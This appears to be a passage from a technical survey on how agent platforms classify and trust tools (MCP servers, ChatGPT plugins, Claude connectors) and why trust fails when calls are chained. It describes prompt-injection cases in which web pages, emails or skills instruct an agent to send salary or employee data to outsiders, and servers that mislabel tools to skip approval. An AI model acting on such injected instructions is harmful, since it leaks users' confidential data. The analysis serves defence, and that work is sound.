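# Trust classes for tools in language-model agents, and whether trust survives when calls are chained

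## How language-model agents call tools, and where trust comes in

A language-model agent is a large language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model uses that text to choose the next action. Most of these actions are calls to tools. A tool is an ordinary program, such as a file reader, a web search or a mail client, that is represented to the model only by a name, a description and a list of arguments. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the surrounding program the harness and define an agentic model as the model plus its harness. This distinction matters for security because the model produces only text, and the harness or a tool must act on that text for anything to happen outside the conversation.

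NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, a 2025 note from the US standards agency, sorts tools by whether they only read or also write, and by whether they work in a trusted setting or on something like the open internet. A research agent's tool for reading web pages therefore falls into a different category from a coding agent's tool for writing to a trusted repository.

Agent platforms also sort tools by origin. A tool may come from the company that provides the agent, from an outside publisher whose work the company has reviewed, or from a user who adds it on the spot without review. A tool's trust class is the category the platform gives it on grounds like these. The class determines what the tool may do and when a person has to approve a call.

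### A salary summary in four calls

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) opens with an office task in which an agent has to prepare an executive summary. The agent calls `read_file` to open a salary spreadsheet, `fetch_url` to get industry benchmarks from the web, `summarize` to condense the two, and `send_email` to send the result to a distribution list. Every tool works as intended and every call passes its own permission check, but the outcome still breaks company policy because salary data meant for internal use has gone out in an email.

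Jiang and colleagues leave open who wrote the four tools. Suppose it was as follows.

| Tool | Who built it | Whose authority the call uses | What it handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | The company that provides the agent | The user's right to open the file | The salary spreadsheet |
| `fetch_url` | An outside publisher, after the company's review | Nobody's in particular, since the page is public | Text that strangers wrote |
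| `summarize` | A developer unknown to the company; the user registered the tool that morning | None of the user's | The spreadsheet and the web page together |
| `send_email` | The company that provides the agent | The user's mailbox | The finished summary |

The row for `summarize` is unusual because the tool needs no permission from the user but receives the whole spreadsheet. If the tool runs on its developer's machine, the salaries leave the company before the agent sends any email.

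### From registration to result

Before an agent can call `summarize`, the user gives it the address of a server. The agent and server usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools on separate servers. MCP is now very common. Developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month as of July, according to the project's own release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the host is the AI application, and servers offer the tools. The host creates a component called a client for each server to manage the connection. A server can run on the user's own computer or on somebody else's.

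The client asks the server for its tools, and the server returns a list with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool takes. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry for the model. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool's name needs to be unique only within its own server, so two servers can both offer a `search`, and the host has to tell them apart. It can't rely on the server's name for itself to do this, since another server may use the same one. A server can also add or change tools later. To be notified of changes, a host must subscribe to notices that the protocol does not guarantee to deliver.

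Next the description enters the model's context, which is all the text the model works from when it produces its next output, including the operator's instructions, the user's request, tool definitions and earlier results. Some hosts load every definition at the start. For a large collection, that takes about 150,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), compared with about 2,000 when the host loads definitions on demand, according to Model Context Protocol's *Client best practices*. GitHub's command-line coding agent loads them on demand, starting with its built-in tools and a way to look up the rest, according to GitHub's *Tool search*. Either way, the model's choice of `summarize` depends largely on words written by the tool's developer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a paper from the AI company Perplexity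 and Purdue University, count descriptions and schemas among the surfaces open to attack because an adversary who alters them can cause the model to choose the wrong tool.

Skills enter the context in much the same way. A skill is an installable folder of instructions, code and other resources. Agent Skills, the home page of the format, describes three stages. The agent starts with only the name and description of each skill, reads the full instructions when a task matches, and then follows them, running any code in the folder as needed. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives the example of a skill for PDF forms, which includes a script that extracts a form's fields. The agent can run the script without loading its text into the context. A skill therefore gives the agent its author's instructions and code, and Anthropic advises users to install skills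 only from trusted sources and to audit any others before use.

Once the model has the tool definitions, it chooses which tool to call. MCP tools are designed to be "model-controlled", so `summarize` can run without a user pressing a button. The model outputs a short structured text with the tool's name and arguments, which the host extracts and forwards to the right server. The specification recommends that a person be able to refuse any call, and that the host show the arguments before sending them, to guard against leaks. For `summarize`, the argument is the salary table, so an attentive user could stop the transfer. But a host can follow the protocol without implementing either recommendation.

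The program then runs with someone's credentials, which for `send_email` are the user's. MCP recommends OAuth, a standard by which a user grants an application a limited token instead of a password. For model-written scripts, the client guidance describes a setup in which the host keeps the tokens and attaches them as it forwards each call, so the generated code never contains them. This protects the token from theft but not from misuse, because the script still determines which calls are sent with it. Local software can have broader privileges. Li and colleagues point out that in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that works with a user's files and messaging accounts, plugins run inside the central process and inherit its privileges.

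Finally, the host adds the result to the conversation. The output of `fetch_url` is now text in the model's context, in the same form as the user's request. With some hosts, the model instead writes one script that calls several tools. The host runs the script in a sandbox (a closed environment without direct network access), and only the script's final output reaches the model. The spreadsheet could then pass from `read_file` to `summarize` without the model processing the salaries. Under the Model Context Protocol guidance, the host should still treat results from one server as untrusted input to another, and limiting what the script prints does not by itself prevent a leak.

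### When a result contains instructions

Suppose someone has added a line to the web page with the benchmarks, asking any assistant that processes the page to send the full salary table to an outside address "for verification". This is a prompt injection, and it succeeds if the model acts on the line. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines prompt injection as instructions placed in external content to make a model do something the user did not ask for. It is called indirect prompt injection when the instructions are in material that the agent retrieves, and NIST calls this agent hijacking when it leads the agent to take harmful actions.

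Crude prompt injections are easy to spot, but OpenAI gives an example of a subtler one, an email that outside researchers tested against ChatGPT in 2025. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up on restructuring papers, but it includes an instruction for the reader's "assistant tool" to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a compliance system. When the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails, the attack worked half the time. A filter that looks for malicious strings would find little to flag in this email, because detecting the attack requires the information that the compliance system is fictional.

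*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Some later figures are lower. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic measured no successful attacks against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes higher failure rates for attacks that arrive through tools and external content, the route that matters for the salary task.

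These are real gains, but it is hard to know how far to rely on them. An attacker can rewrite and retry, so the success rate of one set of attacks is a poor bound on that of the next. The developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that even an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts came with no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker, and that he would still not deploy a system in which one injection could do irreversible damage. OpenAI similarly concludes that the system around the model should limit the harm even when an attack succeeds.

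### The confused deputy

The pattern is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in SYSX, the directory where it was stored, so the operators had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory. The company's billing records were there too. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

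The user had no right to access the billing file, but got the compiler to use access it had been given for a different purpose. Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from both its operators and its invoker, and had no way to keep the two separate. He also observes that the code for debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when the operators later added the permission for the statistics file.

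In the salary task, the agent is the deputy. It has the user's rights to open the spreadsheet and send mail. The author of the web page has neither right, but can put text in the context the model uses to choose its next call. Li and colleagues describe a two-agent version in which an outsider manipulates one agent into instructing a second, more privileged one.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, the compiler would hold its own for the statistics file, and nobody could gain access to a file just by naming it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification draws on the same distinction in its advice for tools that keep state between calls, such as a shopping basket with an identifier. Where users log in, it treats the identifier as a name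 and not a capability, so the server should check the caller's authorisation on every call.

Capabilities help an agent less than they would have helped the compiler. The compiler's programmers knew which line of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, and needed only a way to express the difference. A model has no such lines of code to distinguish. Giving the agent a capability to mail only the management list would prevent it from mailing the attacker's address, but the web page could still influence what the list receives.

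### Who may learn a thing, and who may influence it

So far, "unsafe" has covered problems with both confidentiality (who may learn a piece of information) and integrity (who may influence it). The salary spreadsheet needs both kinds of protection, since few people may see it and only the payroll office should change it. Anyone can read the web page, but its contents depend on whoever runs the site. The summary draws on both sources, so it is secret because of the spreadsheet and unreliable because of the page.

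Confidentiality and integrity can each fail without the other. In Jiang and colleagues' version of the task, confidentiality fails without an attacker. If instead the web page gives false benchmarks and the summary goes only to people entitled to see salaries, nothing leaks, but a stranger has influenced a decision about pay. Li and colleagues count such subtle distortions as integrity violations, and give the example of an agent that buys from one vendor when another offers the same quality for less.

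Prompt injection often uses a failure of integrity to cause a failure of confidentiality. In OpenAI's analysis, an attacker needs both a source, which is some way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here `fetch_url` gives the attacker a source, and `send_email`, which has an effect outside the conversation, is a sink. `summarize` is also a sink if its server belongs to a stranger.

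### What the class of a tool can settle

Trust classes apply to individual tools. In March 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol wrote that most client programs do not distinguish between tools in this way, and trust a server because the user installed it. A platform with trust classes can record that its own staff wrote `read_file`, that someone reviewed `fetch_url`, and that nobody has looked at `summarize`. The first question is whether such a record is evidence only of where a tool came from, or also of how the tool will behave when its input is a salary file.

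The second question concerns chains, sequences of calls in which earlier results can influence later ones. The same maintainers hold that risk belongs to the whole session and not to any single server, because users combine tools from several servers and the danger depends on the combination. A platform still has to decide what the four calls together may do. It could simply give the chain the lowest class among its tools, here that of `summarize`. Whether that is right depends on whether the trust established in each tool still holds when a model chains them.

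## How agent platforms sort tools by origin and review

OpenAI and Anthropic let outside developers offer tools to users of ChatGPT and Claude, and each company sorts these tools by how much it has reviewed them. A tool's class affects who may add it and what warnings they see. It has much less effect on what the tool can do once added, which depends mostly on separate settings for approving calls.

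### Three routes into ChatGPT

In ChatGPT, an app is a connection to an outside service such as Slack, and a plugin is a package that can contain apps, skills or both. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes a directory with public plugins, plugins from the user's workplace, and personal plugins that the user made or received from someone else. Site tools are a separate feature: actions that an open web page makes available to ChatGPT.

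OpenAI built some of the apps itself, but this does not give them access to anything. ChatGPT connects to Outlook, Teams and SharePoint through an application that OpenAI has registered with Microsoft, and some actions need consent from the organisation's Microsoft administrator. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, this consent does not turn on the actions in ChatGPT or connect anyone's account. The ChatGPT administrator and the user may each still have a step to complete.

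To list a plugin in the public directory, an outside developer must verify a personal or business identity. OpenAI rejects plugins published under an unverified name. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes the remaining steps. The developer uploads the package, and automated checks run on its descriptions and skills. If the plugin uses an MCP server, the developer proves control of the server's domain by placing a token from OpenAI at a set address there, and OpenAI scans the server's tools. The developer then gives the review team a video, five requests the plugin should handle and three it should not act on, plus a test account if the service requires a login. Setup and validation errors block a submission, but the developer can send other automated findings to the reviewers unresolved.

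A published plugin must also meet OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*. Each tool's description must match what the tool does, and the developer must declare whether the tool only reads, whether it can destroy anything, and whether it deals with open-ended destinations such as the public web. Developers may not hide operations behind one generic tool that runs whatever it is given, because reviewers could not examine each operation. They also may not write descriptions that steer the model toward or away from other plugins.

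The guidelines also require each tool to work independently, without instructing the model to call another plugin. This makes it possible to review plugins one at a time, but users can still combine them. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains that one prompt can involve several apps, for instance to retrieve internal data and then create a ticket from it, and that reviewed and custom servers can work in the same conversation.

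Some published plugins have an "OpenAI Verified" badge. OpenAI works with selected developers to review these plugins for quality, reliability and usefulness, and warns that the badge does not replace an organisation's own privacy, security or vendor review.

OpenAI's public plugin directory doesn't accept lifecycle hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set moments in an agent's work, such as before or after a tool call. Developers have to remove hooks before submitting a plugin. If the plugin depends on them, OpenAI tells the developer to distribute it for manual installation in the desktop version of Codex, its coding agent. Hooks therefore reach users only outside the public review, although they can do more than most components because they run whether or not the model chooses to call them.

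Custom servers are the third route. A user enters the server's address, sets up authentication, ticks a box to accept a risk warning, and reviews the tools that ChatGPT finds. OpenAI does not verify these servers and advises users to connect only ones they trust. In June, OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) still described a process that required Developer Mode, a beta setting for people who know how to test apps safely. Users now accept a warning for each server instead. According to the whitepaper, OpenAI also applies some automatic safeguards to custom servers. It blocks known malicious domains, checks actions that can write, and moderates tool calls.

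### When a developer changes a tool

OpenAI scans the servers of published plugins every day. A change that passes the automated checks goes live without a new submission. If the scan flags a change to an existing tool, ChatGPT keeps using the last approved description, and new tools stay unavailable until they are approved. Changes to a plugin's skills take longer because the developer has to upload a new package and go through review again.

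For a custom server in a workspace, ChatGPT uses a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and their inputs, taken when an administrator approved the connection. It does not use later changes until an administrator reviews them. In Enterprise workspaces, the administrator sees what changed in each action, and new actions are off by default. If the server no longer matches the snapshot, calls can fail, and OpenAI does not alert the administrator that a review is due. A user testing a server directly can update its tools with a Refresh button, as OpenAI's *Connect and test your plugin* explains.

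Although custom tools are the less trusted class, a person in the workspace has to approve a change to one, while a change to a published tool may need only an automated scan. In both cases the developer runs the server and can change its code without changing the tools' descriptions or inputs.

Workspace administrators can also import a whole catalogue of plugins from a GitHub repository, and ChatGPT then updates those plugins from the repository daily. Anyone who can change the repository can therefore affect what reaches users, so an organisation that imports plugins this way needs to control access to the repository as carefully as the original import.

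### Personal, Business and Enterprise accounts

According to OpenAI's help article, personal Pro accounts can connect custom servers only to read and fetch, while Business, Enterprise and Edu (education) workspaces have full access, including tools that write. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, however, lists Plus and Pro accounts as eligible for both reading and writing.

In a Business workspace, only administrators and owners can create and publish custom connections. Enterprise and Edu administrators can let selected members connect and test servers, but only administrators and owners can publish them to everyone else. In Enterprise, the permissions to create plugins with MCP servers and to upload plugins are off by default.

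The defaults for ordinary apps also differ. Business workspaces start with apps enabled, while new Enterprise and Edu workspaces start with a selected set, and administrators generally have to enable anything new. Enterprise and Edu administrators can also give different roles access to different apps and switch off individual actions within an app. Business administrators mostly decide whether the whole workspace has an app.

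In the salary task, the user registered `summarize` that morning. In a Business workspace, this would have required an administrator or owner, and in an Enterprise workspace, a permission that most members don't have by default. On a personal account, the user wouldn't have needed anyone else's approval.

An employee could therefore try to get around the company's controls by using a personal account for work. Enterprise customers can partly prevent this by asking OpenAI to block accounts with a company email address from connecting to supported apps in outside workspaces, but existing connections stay in place. The workspace's rules may also not apply in Codex, because ChatGPT's controls on custom connectors do not directly govern Codex on the command line or in a code editor. Administrators have to set a separate policy for Codex there, which can limit which MCP servers people may enable.

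### Which calls need a person's approval

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings. With "Always ask", ChatGPT requests approval before it reads or changes anything. "Allow read actions" lets it read without asking, and "Allow low-risk actions" also lets it make changes that count as low-risk. "Allow all actions" removes the remaining approval prompts, but it is available only for some individual apps or accounts. On some personal accounts, an approval prompt includes an "Always allow" button, which members of managed workspaces do not get. None of the settings refers to who built the app.

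Administrators can also restrict the arguments of a call. The whitepaper's example is an email tool whose recipient field accepts only addresses in an approved domain. This would prevent `send_email` from mailing the salary table to an attacker's outside address, but not to an internal distribution list whose members are not allowed to see it.

The server's developer classifies a tool as reading or writing, and that classification can determine whether the user is asked for approval. MCP lets a server attach annotations to each tool, including one that marks it as read-only. According to Model Context Protocol, clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can declare a tool read-only and delete files anyway. In Developer Mode, ChatGPT respects the read-only annotation and treats any tool without it as a write action. This default is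 cautious when an honest developer forgets the annotation, but a dishonest one can add it to a tool that writes to avoid the usual request for approval.

Even an accurate annotation would not protect the salaries. OpenAI's guidelines classify a computation that changes nothing as read-only, and `summarize` fits that description. Under "Allow read actions", ChatGPT could call it without asking and send the spreadsheet outside the company as an argument. The limit on Pro accounts in the help article would not prevent this, since it allows reading. OpenAI does list sharing sensitive financial information among the things that may require additional review, so ChatGPT might still stop the call, but only because of what the arguments contained. The whitepaper accordingly advises organisations to treat any data sent to a custom server as shared externally.

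### Claude's three labels

Anthropic calls a connection to a tool server a connector and sorts connectors into three classes. For a Verified connector, Anthropic has tested the tools for quality and compatibility, and the connector met its directory policy at the time of review, but Anthropic states that verification is not a security audit. For a Community connector, Anthropic has screened the server but not reviewed it in depth. A Custom connector is one that the user or organisation added by hand, and Anthropic has not reviewed it. Users see a checkmark beside Verified connectors and a label on the other two kinds, and Claude shows a reminder before they connect a Community connector.

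Anthropic scans each submitted server for policy compliance and lists it as Community by default. Developers can't apply for the Verified label. Instead, an automatic assessment selects some servers that seem highly useful to Claude's users, and reviewers run a functional test of every tool on those servers. A server may therefore remain in the Community class only because few people need it, so the Community label alone is not evidence of a problem.

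The open MCP Registry requires developers to prove that they own their server's domain, and OpenAI requires the same for published plugins with a server. Anthropic does not require this proof. Proof of domain ownership helps users tell a company's real server from an impostor's, but a server that passes can still offer harmful tools.

Individuals can add custom connectors on every plan, but only one on the Free plan. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner adds a connector for the organisation, and members then connect with their own accounts. Enterprise organisations can also let other roles add connectors. Anthropic warns that custom connectors link Claude to unverified services, where it can take actions. Users can allow a tool permanently or block it, and Anthropic advises them to choose "Always allow" only for servers they trust.

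Users can also install tools locally as desktop extensions, which are MCP servers that run on the user's own computer with the user's permissions. Installing one takes little more than dragging a file into the settings page and confirming. Organisations can turn extensions off or limit which ones people may install.

The label affects some features, such as whether embedded websites are available, but a Community connector's tools have the same capabilities and access as those of any other connector the user has approved. Developers can change the tools at any time, including after verification, so Anthropic advises watching for unexpected changes in behaviour.

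The labels depend on the connection as well as the software behind it. Anyone with the address of a listed server can add it by hand as a custom connector. When a provider moves a listed server to a new address, existing users stay connected to the old one, which Claude then labels as custom. Some developers list a connector with safe defaults and give enterprise customers a second address with elevated permissions. Anthropic supports this arrangement, but Claude treats the second address as custom even if the developer has a Verified listing.

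Plugins for Claude, which can bundle connectors with skills, go through a separate process. Anthropic checks the submitter's access to GitHub before accepting or publishing a plugin. It says that submissions get a basic automated review, and that plugins with an "Anthropic Verified" badge have had a further review for quality and safety. It also says there are limits to what it can check.

### How the two systems compare

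| Class | Who may add it | What the company checks | What the user sees | Approval of calls | If the tools change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: published plugin | Users whose plan and workspace allow it | Developer's identity; server's domain; automated scans; test cases | A directory listing, with a badge for some | App settings and the risk of the action | Changes that pass a daily scan go live |
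| ChatGPT: custom server | Pro users, at least to read and fetch; Business administrators and owners; Enterprise and Edu members with permission | No review, but automatic safeguards | A risk warning and a list of tools | Same as for published plugins | In a workspace, changes wait for an administrator |
| Claude: Verified connector | Individuals; on Team and Enterprise, an owner | Directory policy; a functional test of each tool | A checkmark | Settings for each tool | The developer can change them at any time |
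| Claude: Community connector | Same as for Verified | An automated scan for policy compliance | A label and a reminder | Same as for Verified | Same as for Verified |
| Claude: Custom connector | Same as for Verified, with one on the Free plan | No review | A warning and a custom label | Same as for Verified | Same as for Verified |

OpenAI and Anthropic each use "verified" for several different things. OpenAI verifies who a developer is, which is evidence of a tool's origin, and separately gives a badge for quality, reliability and usefulness. Anthropic's badge for plugins involves a safety review, while its label for connectors involves a functional test and a policy check. A user who sees the word in two places therefore can't assume it refers to the same checks.

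In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic differ most in how they handle changes to tools. OpenAI either scans new tool definitions or holds them for an administrator, so its approval applies to a particular set of definitions. Anthropic's Verified label means that a connector passed when it was reviewed, and users are left to notice if its tools later behave differently.

Claude and ChatGPT only partly fit the Model Context Protocol maintainers' observation that most clients treat installation itself as the trust signal. Both use reviews and warnings to distinguish between tools before installation. After installation, a Community connector in Claude gets the same access as a Verified one, and ChatGPT's approval settings do not depend on a tool's origin. However, ChatGPT still applies different rules to published plugins and custom servers when their tools change.

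The maintainers also distinguish a company's internal server, whose annotations could safely determine which calls run without approval, from a random server on the internet, whose annotations are at best informative. Neither product's labels make this distinction. In ChatGPT and Claude, an internal payroll server that the company built and a stranger's `summarize` can both be classed as custom. The company knows far more about the first, but the class records only that OpenAI or Anthropic has not reviewed it.

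### Classes based on exposure

Another approach classifies a tool by how much of it the agent has loaded and how freely it can act. *SoK*, a survey of agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), proposes four tiers. At Tier 1, the agent has only a skill's name and description. At Tier 2, it loads the skill's instructions into its context. At Tier 3, the skill can act, for example by calling tools or running code, but each action needs the user's approval or must run in a restricted sandbox. At Tier 4, the skill acts without approval for each step, within permissions set beforehand and under monitoring.

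A skill can move between these tiers even if its author stays the same. Jiang and colleagues would start untrusted skills at Tier 1 and require evidence of provenance before moving them up. A skill that behaves reliably over many supervised runs could move up to Tier 4, and a single safety violation should demote it. How much freedom a skill gets therefore depends on its record as well as its origin. ChatGPT's "Always ask" and "Allow all actions" settings resemble Tiers 3 and 4, but a user can choose either one without a record of reliable behavior.

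Even at Tier 1, a skill's description is text in the model's context and could contain instructions designed to get the agent to load the skill at a higher tier. Jiang and colleagues therefore want the runtime, or harness, to control promotion to higher tiers without relying on the skill's description.

A more serious problem with Tier 2 is that a skill can cause actions without running any code itself. Suppose the user in the salary task adds a skill for formatting executive summaries, and the platform lets the agent read the skill's instructions but not run its code. One instruction is to send every finished summary to an outside address for archiving. A model that follows it can use `send_email`, a platform-built tool that is already available, to send the message with the user's credentials. This is why Jiang and colleagues say that Tier 2 can degrade to Tier 3. If `send_email` runs without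 asking the user, the result is closer to Tier 4.

To prevent this, they would have the runtime enforce a read-only mode while instructions load and put tool calls behind a separate approval channel. The approval channel probably matters more, because the instructions stay in the context after loading and can influence any later call. How much harm a Tier 2 skill can do therefore depends on the agent's other tools and on which of them can run without approval.

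## What a trust class does and does not establish about a tool

A user may take a platform's "verified" label to mean that the tool's publisher is who it claims to be, that the description matches the code, that the code stays within stated limits, and that the content the tool returns is reliable. Each of these four claims needs its own evidence, and a tool can satisfy one and fail another.

### Four claims behind one label

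Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, found a tool described as converting a "local PDF file" to text, but whose code uploads the file to an outside service. Suppose the developer were a well-known company that had proved ownership of its domain and signed the package. Users would know who published the tool, but anyone who gave it a confidential contract would still unknowingly send that contract to a third party.

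An accurate description doesn't limit what a tool can do, either. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) worked with a server for coding assistants that has a `write_file` tool. As described, the tool writes the text it receives to the path it receives, but the original code doesn't restrict that path to the user's project. If the user wants the agent to change only that project but the model picks a path elsewhere on the machine, the tool will still write to it.

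A mail reader written by the company that provides the agent could have an accurate description and be able only to read the inbox, yet it would still return whatever strangers have sent, including any instructions in their messages. In *Agent-Sentry*, a defence that learns an agent's normal patterns of tool use, Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) sort retrieval tools by who controls the data. In a mail client, `get_contacts` and `get_drafts` are trusted because the client manages that data, while `read_emails` and `read_attachments` are untrusted because outsiders can write the content. Sequeira and colleagues assume that the code of all these tools is trustworthy, so their distinction concerns only the output.

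An agent can also trust a tool's output without trusting its code. An anonymous developer's tool for adding up a column of figures may return a total that the agent can easily check, even though nobody knows what else the code does with the figures.

Sorting whole tools by their output is only an approximation. A draft reply usually quotes the message it answers, so `get_drafts` can return a stranger's words too. Labeling each result by who wrote it would be more accurate. The agenda of an MCP working group on annotations includes the related question of whether to annotate tools' responses as well as their definitions.

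The reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly produce evidence about identity and description. Anthropic requires a functional test of every tool for its Verified label. Such a test can show that a PDF converter converts PDFs, but the converter could pass it and also upload every file.

### What annotations add

The read-only annotation is one of four yes-or-no hints that MCP lets a developer attach to a tool. The Model Context Protocol maintainers give these defaults and typical uses:

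| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False | Retry after a failure if true |
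| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities | True | Check the output for untrusted content if true |

Clients must not rely on these hints when they come from an untrusted server. During the review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that can't be trusted. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely.

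As a compromise, the maintainers called every annotation a hint, made distrust the default, and left each client to weigh hints using the information it has about the server. They now also ask whether a proposed annotation is a hint or a contract. If it is valuable only when true, they want the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime to guarantee it. For example, a company that needs to be certain a tool can't send data out should use network controls or a sandbox.

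The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because all four defaults are the cautious values. A client that follows them already assumes that an unannotated tool is destructive and deals with the outside world. A developer can therefore change the client's behaviour only by claiming that a tool is safer than the defaults assume. The client shouldn't rely on that claim from an untrusted server, so it loses nothing by following Hosmer's rule.

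An explicit warning from an unknown server could still help with a client that ignores the defaults, since it might lead the client to ask before a deletion. In practice, few clients respond to such warnings. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced what happens to an ordinary tool call in 41 open-source hosts and developer kits. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive made no difference. Seven of those ask the user about ordinary calls anyway, and the other 32 have no approval step by default. Only OpenAI's Codex CLI used the annotations to decide whether to ask.

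Coverage is also uneven. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 locally run servers at random from the official registry and tried to start each one once, without repairs or credentials. Of the 195 that started, 72 annotated every tool they offered and 122 annotated none (one offered no tools). Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no annotations. The figure was 41.5% in a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, so studies of well-known servers overstate how common annotations are.

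Yao and colleagues also estimated the effect of having every host ask for approval unless a tool's annotations marked it as read-only or non-destructive. They paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications. By default, the tool could run without enforced human approval in 60.7% of the pairs. The stricter rule would reduce this to 5.4%, the pairs in which the developer had annotated a destructive tool as safe. For harmless tools that looked as if they might be destructive, the rule would also raise the share of pairs in which the user has to approve a call from 32.5% to 82.6%.

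This estimate assumes that server developers are honest, in which case wrong annotations are probably mistakes or differences of judgement about what counts as destructive. The rule would protect users well against model mistakes and poorly designed defaults, but hardly at all against a developer who lies in the annotations.

### How often the description matches the code

Shi and colleagues define a mismatch as a tool whose actual function differs from the one in its description, or one with effects that the description leaves out. Their program, DCIChecker, looks for both. For each tool, it extracts the description and collects the code that the tool runs, following calls to other functions in the same project up to three levels deep. It then asks a language model whether the description and code are consistent and, separately, whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, it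 asks a third time and gives the model both sets of reasons.

On 400 real tools that people had also checked, the model found 47% of the mismatches when DCIChecker prompted it only to judge whether description and code agreed. When prompted only to judge whether they disagreed, the model found all the mismatches, but about a fifth of its reports were false alarms. The full procedure, which uses both questions, found 97% of the mismatches, and 96% of its reports were correct.

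DCIChecker found mismatches in 1,907 of 19,200 tools, or 9.93%, and 35% of the 2,214 servers had at least one. Excluding the roughly 2,200 tools with no usable description to compare, the rate was 11.2%. The true rate is probably higher still, because the checker missed five mismatches in a random sample of 200 tools that it had passed. If that proportion holds for all the tools it passed, around 13% of the tools with usable descriptions have a mismatch, and the checker finds about 83% of them, not 97%.

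The most common fault, at 35% of cases, was a description of behavior that the code didn't implement. Undeclared effects made up about a quarter. According to its description, one tool ran queries "safely" on a salaries database, but its code ran any command it received and saved the changes. Another was described as getting the user's approval before placing an order on a financial exchange, but it placed the order without approval. An agent that relied on that description might skip its own confirmation.

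Many of these mismatches can arise without malice. A description can go out of date when the code changes, or a developer may describe a feature before finishing it. Identity checks can't rule out such mismatches, because an honest company with a verified domain can still publish an outdated description.

### What security scanners find

Platforms can't have people read every tool's code, so many rely on scanners, programs that look for signs of danger in tools' descriptions and code. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable these scanners are. They collected 64,611 unique MCP servers and used a team of AI agents to build and repair them, getting more than 37,288 to work well enough to study while running. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky.

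Chen and colleagues call these ratings unreliable because fewer than half of the alerts in a sample they checked by hand were correct, and different scanners gave clearly inconsistent results. Most of the flagged servers could still be unsafe, since one server can have several alerts and a single correct one is enough to make it a risk. But a warning that applies to nearly every server is of little use for deciding which ones to allow.

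Other surveys of the same ecosystem give very different figures. Tim Schipper, who runs a public index of MCP servers, places 63% of them in his lowest risk band. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, also notes that *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) covered 67,057 servers and flagged 833 as vulnerable and 18 for suspicious descriptions, a little over 1% in total. Much of a range this wide must come from what each scanner counts as a risk, rather than from how secure the servers are.

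Scanners also miss real threats. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two open-source scanners on 120 generated malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. One scanner, mcp-scan, detected four, all with malicious text in their tool descriptions. Shi and colleagues found that a newer scanner, Snyk's Agent Scan, flagged only 50 of 197 tools with confirmed mismatches between description and code. Agent Scan wasn't designed to find such mismatches, but a platform that treated a clean scan as evidence of an accurate description would often be wrong.

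Better methods reduce false alarms. The scanner in *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) extracts the code behind each tool, has a language model propose possible attacks, and discards proposals that fail fixed checks on the code's structure and types. The researchers tested 150 of its reports in a sandbox and confirmed 124, or 83%. That is a much higher share than for the scanners Chen and colleagues studied, but it doesn't measure how many dangers the scanner missed.

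A clean result can also mean that the scanner never examined the code. In September 2026, Schipper's index had read the source of 66,212 of its 74,101 servers. He withholds a good grade from any server whose source the index hasn't analysed and marks it "insufficient evidence", a label that applied to 1,944 servers. He writes that most dashboards show these servers in the same green as servers that were scanned with no findings. A trust class based on scans needs to distinguish between the two.

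### Analysing code and confining it

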